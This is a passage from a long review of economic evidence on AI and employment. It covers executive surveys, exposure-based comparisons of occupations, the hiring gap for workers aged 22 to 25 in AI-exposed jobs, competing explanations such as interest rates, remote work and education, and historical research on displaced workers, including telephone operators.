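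Managers can say how much of a change in staff numbers they attribute to AI, which company records can't show. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report a survey of 734 finance executives for Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. Executives at firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% on average in 2026, while those at smaller firms expected a rise of less than 0.1%. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers imply a fall of less than 0.4%.

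Baslandze and colleagues also converted this percentage into a number of jobs. Executives had chosen from ranges, such as a fall of 1% to 5%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, in this case a 3% fall. They then weighted the answers to match the American mix of sectors and firm sizes, gave bigger employers extra weight, and applied the results to official employment figures for each sector.

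| Sector | Expected effect of AI on jobs in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill services | −271,290 | −443,692 to −98,888 |
| Finance | −111,243 | −148,024 to −74,462 |
| Low-skill services | −61,638 | −209,484 to +86,208 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −57,665 | −124,403 to +9,072 |
| Total | −501,836 | −741,394 to −262,279 |

In March 2026, Fortune reported the total as 502,000 jobs, nine times the 55,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI in 2025. The 55,000 are announced layoffs, while the 502,000 is an expected net change in employment, which includes vacancies that firms never fill and subtracts jobs that AI creates. 44% of the executives described roles or responsibilities that AI would replace, which Fortune misreported as 44% planning AI-related job cuts. An executive who expects AI to take over data entry may plan to give the clerk other work.

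The six-digit total is also less precise than it looks. If 23% of large firms expected a fall of 1% to 5% and the rest expected no change, the method would give an average fall of 0.7%. But if all the firms in that 23% expected a fall of 1%, the true average would be only 0.2%. The confidence interval allows for the small sample but not for this kind of error. The answers are also forecasts, and according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), most of them came in between 11 November and 16 December 2025, before the AI systems released in 2026 were available.

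In a separate survey covering a longer period, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% and lower headcount by 1.2% over three years (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Atlanta Fed). If productivity here means output per worker, these figures imply that output will rise by about 1%, so executives expect to use a little less than half of the gain to produce more and the rest to employ fewer people. In the employment formula, φsε would be about 0.47, well below the break-even value of 1.

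In March 2026, executives also expected AI to lower hiring over the next year by 0.8% for workers with degrees and 1.1% for those without. A 1% fall in hiring is a much smaller change than a 1% fall in headcount, so these figures are not a sign of a sharp worsening, even though they are nearly as large as the three-year fall in headcount.

Barrero and colleagues think their estimates are too pessimistic about total employment, because executives can't report jobs at firms that don't exist yet and may not allow for the extra demand from higher incomes. So far, firms seem to be changing jobs more often than removing them. In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey, just over a third of service firms that used AI had retrained workers because of it, and retraining was much more common than replacement.

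### Why the results differ

Firm size explains some of the disagreement. The heavy spenders in the Ramp data had 27 employees on average, while many of the listed companies in Rice and Guerrini's study would probably count as large in the CFO survey. Large employers can turn small time savings into job cuts more easily. A company with 100 clerks who each save 13% of their time can manage with 87, but a company with one bookkeeper who saves the same share still needs that bookkeeper. A small firm also has more room to grow by winning customers from others. Reports from large companies have become more negative over time. In the latest survey by S&P Global, the share of large enterprises reporting job reductions from AI exceeded the share reporting gains by 8 percentage points.

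Size can't account for everything, because small firms in the CFO survey expected almost no growth from AI. Their median planned spending for 2026 was $357 per employee, close to the $404 a year that heavy spenders in the Ramp study paid at first. If that level of spending typically raised headcount by 10%, executives at small firms should have expected far more than a 0.1% increase. They may have failed to connect growth with AI, but most of the growth in the Ramp data more likely had other causes.

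The firms also differ in how much AI they use and what kind. Light spenders paid $2.78 a month per employee, enough to buy one $20 chatbot subscription for every seven workers. Like the Danish workplaces, these firms had mostly added a chatbot to existing jobs, and they had no measurable change in staff numbers. Heavy spenders were more likely to buy coding agents and connect AI to their own software. The Danish records stop in December 2024 and Ramp's in February 2026, so neither study covers the more capable agents released since then.

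When adopters take business from rivals, as in the example of the translation agencies, comparing the two counts the transfer twice. If an adopter with 100 staff hires five people and a rival of the same size dismisses five, a study comparing them would report a gain of about 10%, although total employment hasn't changed. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that losses at rivals are unlikely in Denmark, because adopters there did not grow and so had no reason to take customers or workers from others. The heavy spenders in the Ramp data did grow, so that argument doesn't apply to them.

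Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can understate AI's effect on hiring. If both hold back on hiring because they expect AI to improve, both have fewer vacancies, but the comparison shows no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest this hiring restraint as one possible reason early-career employment fell at both kinds of workplace in Denmark.

A firm's headcount can stay stable while the mix of its workers changes. In the CFO survey, executives expected routine clerical jobs to fall by more than 2 percentage points as a share of staff by 2028, mostly at large firms, and skilled technical jobs to grow, mainly at small ones. A displaced clerk may therefore have to change employer as well as occupation. In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues used Revelio's data to compare groups of workers within large American and European firms. They found that early-career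 employment had fallen since 2022, and further in occupations more exposed to AI. They measured exposure rather than adoption, so their results don't show that AI caused the decline, but they do show that there can be large differences between a firm's younger and older workers that aren't visible in its total headcount.

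## What do national employment data show, and why do young workers stand out?

National data show no clear loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. However, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in those occupations, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Researchers disagree about how much of this fall AI has caused.

Jobs that move from one firm to a rival cancel out in national data, which avoids one problem with studies of individual firms. But official surveys record little about which employers use AI. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, adds that the American government doesn't link its data on AI adoption to data on what happened to the workers. Researchers therefore usually compare occupations by their exposure to AI.

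### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Researchers sort occupations into more and less exposed groups and measure how employment or unemployment changed in each after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then subtract the change in the less exposed group from the change in the more exposed one. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

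In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) divided American occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose less in the most exposed fifth (0.30 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.94 points).

This difference measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A simple comparison in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) suggested that AI had raised unemployment by 1.2 points in the more exposed half of occupations. But the paper also found that unemployment in the two groups had been moving differently before ChatGPT existed. A likely reason is that the less exposed half lost more jobs in the pandemic and so had more to recover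 afterwards.

The researchers then gave more weight to the less exposed occupations where unemployment had previously moved in a similar way to unemployment in exposed occupations. With this weighting, the effect on unemployment was negligible. Weekly earnings in exposed occupations still rose by $89 more than in less exposed ones, in 2010 prices. But in April 2024 the survey changed how it records very high earnings, which could account for part of that difference.

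AI can also affect the comparison group. When a displaced bookkeeper becomes a care worker, the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss in an exposed occupation and a gain in a less exposed one. Comparisons between firms have the same problem when one firm takes business from another. If AI reduced employment equally in every occupation, the comparison would show no effect.

### No clear loss overall

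SIEPR extended Eckhardt and Goldschlag's analysis into 2026. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The increase is still smaller for the most exposed workers, but the gap has nearly disappeared. If the original and extended analyses measure from the same starting point, unemployment rose by almost half a point among the most exposed fifth after early 2025 and fell slightly among the least exposed. That could be an early effect of AI or ordinary survey variation.

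Displaced workers might also stop looking for work or change occupation, and neither would show up as unemployment. Eckhardt and Goldschlag checked both and found that the most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force and had not become more likely to move to less exposed occupations. The results were similar across five measures of exposure, although on two of them unemployment rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

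Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) looked at whether workers were moving between occupations unusually fast. The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but the change had begun before generative AI spread. Exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment. The Lab reached much the same conclusion in early 2026, describing a labour market that "largely reflects stability", according to Fortune (2026).

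Exposure scores may be a poor guide to where employers use AI. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory therefore used records of how people use the company's Claude models. They counted a task as covered only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people were already using Claude for it at work. They gave full automation twice the weight of assistance. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75% of their work. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

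Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant difference in unemployment between the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and those with no exposure. But they estimate that their method could detect a widening of the gap only if it reached about one percentage point. In a quarter of the American labour force, one point is roughly 400,000 people, nearly three times the number of layoffs that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. The comparison could therefore have missed those layoffs even if AI had caused all of them and none of the laid-off workers had found another job.

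However, Chen and colleagues cite work by Dominski and Lee in which rising exposure to AI came with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes the overall evidence as inconclusive.

### How large a loss could the data hide?

A finding of "no clear effect" can mean that AI displaced hardly anyone, or that the data are too noisy to tell. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated the largest employment loss consistent with the data. They compared it with a benchmark called full conversion, in which every hour AI saves becomes lost employment.

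Their main calculation, which uses the Yale Budget Lab's way of grouping occupations, works roughly as follows:

1. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed American adults under 65 used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. On average, an hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours.
2. Meng and Chen assume that AI use is proportional to exposure. Their figures then imply that the share of hours spent using AI was just under 13 percentage points higher in the more exposed group than in the less exposed one.
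3. Under full conversion, employment in the more exposed group would therefore have fallen by about 4.6% relative to the other group (just under 13 × 0.36).
4. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed group actually grew about 1.3% more. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a relative loss of 5.0% to a relative gain of 7.6%, so it includes a loss of 4.6%.

Meng and Chen express the result per unit of AI time. The largest loss consistent with the data is 0.39, slightly above the full-conversion benchmark of 0.36. In a second published comparison, which groups occupations differently, the largest such loss is 0.45 and the benchmark is 0.35.

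The main result only narrowly fails to exclude full conversion. When Meng and Chen removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, the upper bound fell to 0.38. An earlier run of that version with 499 simulated samples appeared to exclude full conversion, but a run with almost two million did not. The result also depends on the difference in AI use between the groups that they assume in the second step. If the real difference were more than about 10% larger, the data would exclude full conversion. The limited evidence suggests that it is smaller, because across 22 broad occupational groups AI use rises with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they assume. A smaller difference would make the employment data even less informative.

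None of this is evidence that full conversion happened. The central estimate is a small relative gain in employment, and workers in Korea and Denmark said that much of the time they saved went to leisure or other tasks. Full conversion would remove only about 2% of working hours nationally, because AI doesn't yet save much time. But that figure leaves out AI that works without an employee, such as a chatbot that answers customers, so displacement could in principle exceed it. The overall results make it unlikely that AI has caused mass job losses so far, but they can't show that it has had no effect.

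### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

A large employment loss in a small group can also be hard to see in an average. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found such a loss among young workers, using records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

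Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 1,000 of these young workers employed in November 2022, about 570 were in the more exposed occupations. By June 2026, that number had fallen to 507. If it had grown by 10% as well, it would have reached 627, so the shortfall is 120 workers, or 19%. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

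The 19% is therefore a gap between young workers in more exposed occupations and those in less exposed ones, and more than half of it would exist even if the less exposed occupations had not grown. Those occupations grew from 430 young workers to 473, so the total number of young workers fell by only 2%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The youngest group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so its losses hardly affect total employment.

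The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before in both the most and least exposed occupations, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed. If AI caused the displacement, it has therefore mostly affected young people who were not hired, rather than those who already had jobs.

To test whether the type of AI use matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, which separates automation, where users hand over a whole task, from collaboration, where they work on it with the model. They compared occupations on both kinds of use at once. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, 4% among those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1% among those over 40. Collaboration had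 no such association among young workers, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth.

Young workers may be more vulnerable because they have more codified than tacit knowledge. A new accounting graduate knows the rules from textbooks, which language models have also learned from, while an experienced accountant knows which clients tend to hide problems. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education, so it is weaker evidence than the result for experienced workers.

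Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, both for people who stayed in their jobs and for young people who had just started. This is a little surprising, because lower demand for young workers should eventually reduce what employers offer them. Salaries may be slow to adjust, or the changes may be in bonuses and shares, which the payroll data don't include.

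### Do other data show the same decline?

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the sample contains more exposed occupations than the economy does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In the survey, the gap was only 2 points and was not statistically significant.

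The payroll data and the survey show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, however, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 7 points in the payroll data but moved ahead by 25 in the survey. A 2024 change in the Census Bureau's population weights accounts for part of this difference. The decline among young office workers is therefore probably real, but 19% is likely too high for the whole country.

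In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, checked this against official records that link employees to employers. Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by exposure and followed employment among people aged 22 to 24. Their employment fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release (Meng and Chen give the preferred estimate as 12.4%), while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Again, the main cause was a fall in hiring, and the pattern appeared in most sectors.

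These records don't identify occupations, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed. But the records don't depend on which firms use a particular payroll service. Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. That rate is hires divided by employees, so it can recover because there are fewer employees, even if the missing jobs haven't come back.

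Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the same pattern in a monthly government survey. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in AI-exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. This result was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

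All these studies measure what AI could affect, not whether an employer has adopted it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build or run generative AI systems in its own work. In their May 2026 version, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms had done so by March 2025. They used LinkedIn profiles to count each firm's junior and senior employees.

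Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters in early 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, after six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm, such as weak sales, gave about the same result.

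Adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do, but those for senior jobs did not. As in the payroll data, slower hiring caused most of the decline in junior employment. Junior staff at adopters became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

The fall began only months after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. A firm that expects to need fewer junior analysts in two years can avoid layoffs then by hiring fewer now. If those firms overestimated AI, the decline may be temporary.

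The study's findings contrast with the Ramp data, in which entry-level headcount rose at firms that spent heavily on AI. But those firms were small on average, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were about five times the size of the other firms in their sample. A small, fast-growing start-up may need junior staff even if each one produces more.

Adopters employed only about 16% of the workers in the sample. If adopters had an average share of juniors and nothing changed at other firms, a 9% fall in adopters' junior employment would lower junior employment across all firms by about 1.4%. That is too little to explain the national decline. Either many firms that never advertised for AI specialists also cut junior hiring because of AI, or something else was reducing junior employment.

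### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, which sells AI, argues that higher rates are a more likely cause than AI of the fall in young people's employment. Job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

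Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. If employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year in an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, the number aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, but no new 22-year-olds arrive. In the older groups, workers who age in replace those who age out, so the numbers stay the same.

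Two pieces of evidence support this explanation. In Iscenko and Curto Millet's data, advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, but the junior ones should have fallen more if AI were the cause. Advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more than those for other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had reacted to earlier rate changes. Accounting for these estimates barely changed the gap among young workers. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, often had little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Two other findings count against the hiring-freeze argument. The gap was similar in jobs that don't require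 a degree, and workers aged out of the youngest group at about the same rate as before.

They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on software companies or banks. Tucker used a different method and estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline among young workers, but not the sudden fall in hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at adopters was unusually sensitive to unexpected rate changes.

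The timing is still evidence against AI as the main cause of the decline in 2022 and early 2023. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls in response to such criticism, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024, according to SIEPR. By then AI tools were much better and more firms used them. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain much of the early decline, but they are a less convincing explanation for why the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the year to mid-2026.

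### Remote work

Working from home spread at about the same time as AI and in many of the same occupations. It can make junior staff less attractive to employers because they need more supervision and learn partly by watching colleagues. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Across occupations, the correlation between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work was 0.77. Software developers, for example, rank high on both measures, while electricians rank low.

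AI exposure alone predicted a large fall in the junior share of new hires. By 2025, the predicted fall was about 5 percentage points larger in occupations one standard deviation above average exposure than in those one standard deviation below. Remote work alone predicted a fall of the same size. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

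Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors from 2023 to 2025 than firms with a similar mix of occupations. This is better evidence than exposure alone because it is based on the remote work firms actually offered, although these firms may differ in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that they may also adopt AI sooner, in which case some of the apparent effect of remote work could be an effect of AI.

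In the payroll data, accounting for remote work reduces the gap only slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer young hires. They also found a gap in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job seniority. Nobody has yet resolved the disagreement, and Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out large effects of AI.

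### Education

Education affects the payroll results much more. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. The first column covers firms that ADP has served since 2018, and the second covers those it has served since 2021.

| What the comparison accounts for | Gap, firms since 2018 | Gap, firms since 2021 |
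|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points | 19 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 17 points |
| Remote work | 15 points | 19 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | 6 points |
| All three | 8 points | 5 points |

The gaps in the last two rows are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, in which case the smaller gaps are closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be especially good at the work graduates do, because universities teach codified knowledge. Then accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, and the larger gaps are better estimates.

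The data can't easily separate the effects of AI exposure from problems specific to graduates, because almost no occupations combine many graduates with little exposure. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, so problems specific to graduates can't be the whole explanation. But in occupations where most workers are graduates, employment fell at nearly all levels of exposure, which suggests that something besides AI was also hurting young graduates.

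### Earlier booms and recessions

The employment gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, office staff could work from home while restaurants and shops closed. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of that fall to the end of the pandemic boom. The other 17 points came after November 2022, when the gap had already returned to its earlier level, so a return to normal alone does not explain them.

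Recessions can produce a similar pattern without AI. Meng and Chen report comparable relative declines for young workers in exposed industries around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Employers often protect existing staff by cutting recruitment, which hurts people looking for a first job. This time total employment has kept growing, so a recession is not the explanation, but hiring has been weak across the economy. In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute identifies the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Only about 10% of young graduates work in the technology industry, so a slump there can't explain those difficulties on its own. The payroll gap also changes little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computing jobs.

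Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found the gap, don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. In a summary of their revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they warn that their comparisons within firms have become more sensitive to the choice of method since they improved their data. AI is the most natural explanation for why the decline is greatest among young people and in jobs where AI automates tasks. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole 19%, given how much education matters and how early the decline began.

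### Where the missing hires went

Some young people who don't get a job in an exposed occupation may have stayed in the job they already had, taken a different one or returned to education, as Massenkoff and McCrory point out. They found no rise in unemployment among young workers from exposed occupations. But the survey classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any occupation.

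Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. In the payroll data, growth in occupations less exposed to AI made up for most, but not all, of the jobs young workers lost in more exposed ones. These aggregate figures don't show whether the same people moved from one kind of work to the other. For example, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer may now work in a shop while someone else got the new nursing job.

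## What happens to workers who lose their jobs to new technology?

Many workers who lose their jobs to new technology earn less for years, especially if they had held the job for a long time or have to change occupation. Young people who would have entered the same occupation may do better, because they can choose a different one from the start. Nearly all of this evidence comes from earlier technologies, since there is very little data on what happens to people after AI takes over their work.

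Economists and statistical agencies call people "displaced workers" if they lose a job because their employer closes, moves or cuts positions. Most displaced workers did not lose their jobs to technology, but research on them shows how losing a job harms people.

### How much laid-off workers lose

The best-known estimate comes from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, during a deep recession. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms later earned about 25% less a year than they would have otherwise.

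The hard part is working out what they would have earned. Suppose a steelworker earned $24,000 in 1979, lost the job in 1982 and earned $20,000 in 1986. Pay has fallen by $4,000, but if similar workers who kept their jobs now earn $26,000, the loss is $6,000. Jacobson and colleagues estimated such losses from quarterly earnings records for 1974 to 1986, with an equation of the form

y_it = a_i + g_t + b × x_it + Σ_k d_k × D^k_it + e_it

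Here y_it is the earnings of worker i in quarter t, a_i is that worker's usual earnings, g_t is whatever affected everyone in that quarter, x_it covers age and sex, and e_it is random variation. D^k_it equals 1 if the worker left the firm k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, so d_k measures the effect on earnings k quarters after the job ended. Negative values of k refer to quarters before the job ended.

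The sample had 9,568 workers who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed. All had been with the same employer since at least 1974. The researchers focused on firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak, because a firm that closes much of its business lets go of more than just its weakest staff.

Workers' earnings at these firms began to fall behind about three years before they left. The gap was about $1,000 a quarter by the last quarter before they left. Six years after, it was $1,500 a quarter and had hardly narrowed since the third year. Comparing later earnings only with those in the last year before the job ended would have made the estimated loss nearly 50% smaller.

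The study leaves out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so it misses some of the people who fared worst. But it makes the cost of one job loss look larger by comparing people who lost their jobs with people who kept theirs until at least the end of 1986, which ordinary workers can't be sure of doing.

Losses also depend on the state of the economy. Long-term losses around Pittsburgh, where unemployment averaged 13.5% in 1982 and 1983, were $700 a quarter larger than around Philadelphia, where it averaged 8.5%. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that if the whole state had done as well as Philadelphia, the average loss would have been only 30% smaller. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter found that national conditions had a bigger effect. They estimated that American men whose long-held jobs ended in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth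 of their former earnings over the next two decades if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%.

### Why their pay stays lower

An experienced claims handler knows their insurance company's systems and procedures, but that knowledge is worth little to another employer. The company may also have paid more than its competitors for the same work. If no other insurer is hiring, the handler may have to move to an occupation that makes less use of their skills.

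The Pennsylvania data give some idea of how much each of these matters. The table shows long-term earnings losses by the kind of job people found next.

| New job | Laid off from manufacturing | Laid off from other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same industry | 20% | 18% |
| Different industry, same sector | 18% | 22% |
| Different sector | 38% | 34% |

The 34% figure is imprecise because few people moved into manufacturing. People who change sector may also differ from those who don't. For example, they may have switched because nobody in their old sector would hire them. But even people who stayed in the same industry lost about a fifth of their earnings, so much of the loss seems to come from leaving a particular employer.

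Lost seniority doesn't fully explain this. If pay rises fastest in the first years of a job, people who start again should gradually catch up, but in Pennsylvania they didn't. Later American research suggests that moving to a lower-paying employer explains about half of the loss for people laid off from manufacturing firms, and less than half overall.

Workers who lose their jobs to new technology probably struggle mainly because demand for their skills has fallen. Research by the economist Sarah Bana suggests that laid-off workers' difficulties depend more on their skills than on what their old employers produced. If software takes over payroll, a payroll clerk from a steel mill and one from a hospital face much the same problem.

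Young workers have had less time to build up skills or pay that depend on one employer. *Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adults* (2003) suggests that researchers may have neglected young workers because they assumed this group would be harmed less by losing a job.

### When the old occupation requires new skills

New technology can increase the earnings a worker loses after a layoff, even if it didn't cause the layoff. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) estimates that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. For example, an architect who can't use the latest design software may keep a job for years at a firm that doesn't need it. If the firm closes and most vacancies require the software, the architect may have to take lower-paid work in another occupation.

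To measure such changes, the researchers compared how often online job ads in each occupation required computer or software skills in 2007 and 2017. They then matched this with a government survey of people who had lost their jobs. According to Braxton and Taska's summary, people from occupations where these requirements grew fastest lost the most, and the result came from those who switched occupation.

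The study's online appendix includes a simple model of why the average loss can be large even though some people gain. Suppose new technology raises pay in an occupation by a fraction γ for people who can use it. Those who can't use it have to move to an occupation that pays a fraction η less than their old job. If a share π of laid-off workers can't use it, their average pay falls when

π > γ / (γ + η)

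For example, if laid-off workers with the new skills earn 10% more than before and the others earn 30% less, their average pay falls when more than a quarter of them lack the skills. If 40% lack them, average pay falls by 6%.

Occupations whose computer requirements grew quickly did not shrink as a share of employment, and average earnings in them rose faster than in other occupations. But steady employment in an occupation is weak evidence that its workers are safe, because employers may be filling the jobs with different people. The occupations that changed most also had more graduates and more older workers, and involved more mental than manual work.

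The 45% figure covers people who lost their jobs for any reason, and it is not the share of layoffs that technology caused. It also concerns ordinary software up to 2017. AI could have a similar effect if employers start to expect skills that people in long-held jobs never needed, or a weaker one if AI tools prove easier to learn than older software.

Workers can also lose from technology that helps people do their jobs. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technology that saves labour from technology that augments it. Labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers already in the occupation. Labour-augmenting technology predicted higher employment in the occupation as a whole, but losses for its older and highly paid workers. Their experience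 may be worth less once there is a new way to do the work.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, AT&T introduced dial telephones and mechanical switches in one city after another, until they served more than half of the national network. The timing often had little to do with local conditions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, not until 1939.

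In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences to study the operators and the young women who would have followed them into the job. They linked census records ten years apart, using family trees from a genealogy website to find women who had changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

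Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. This effect is small relative to the 50% to 80% drop in the number of young operators because most operators were young and many would have left anyway. Operators over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the work, became about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job, which accounts for more than half of the displacement in that age group. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the switch led to jobs in occupations that typically paid about 5% less.

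A government report from 1933 followed 78 telephone operators for a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, and 33 had found work in other industries, including 10 in shops and 8 in clerical jobs. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

The outcome was different for the next generation. Operator jobs had made up about 2% of employment among young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mostly hired, but the share of these women in work did not fall after the jobs disappeared. More of them became secretaries and typists, and others took lower-paid jobs such as restaurant work. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages for young women fell much. The employment estimate is not very precise, though, and rules out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs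 with slightly less than 90% confidence.

The new secretarial jobs were mostly in industries that had not employed such workers before. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, or where the Great Depression had weakened demand, were less able to replace the lost jobs.

This is encouraging for today's young people, because employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen mainly because of reduced hiring. A student who hasn't yet become a programmer can still train for something else. But the women who might otherwise have become telephone operators needed only a few other occupations to grow. Many became secretaries, whose work mechanical switches could not do. AI, by contrast, affects many office occupations at once, including secretarial work.

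### Dutch firms that automate

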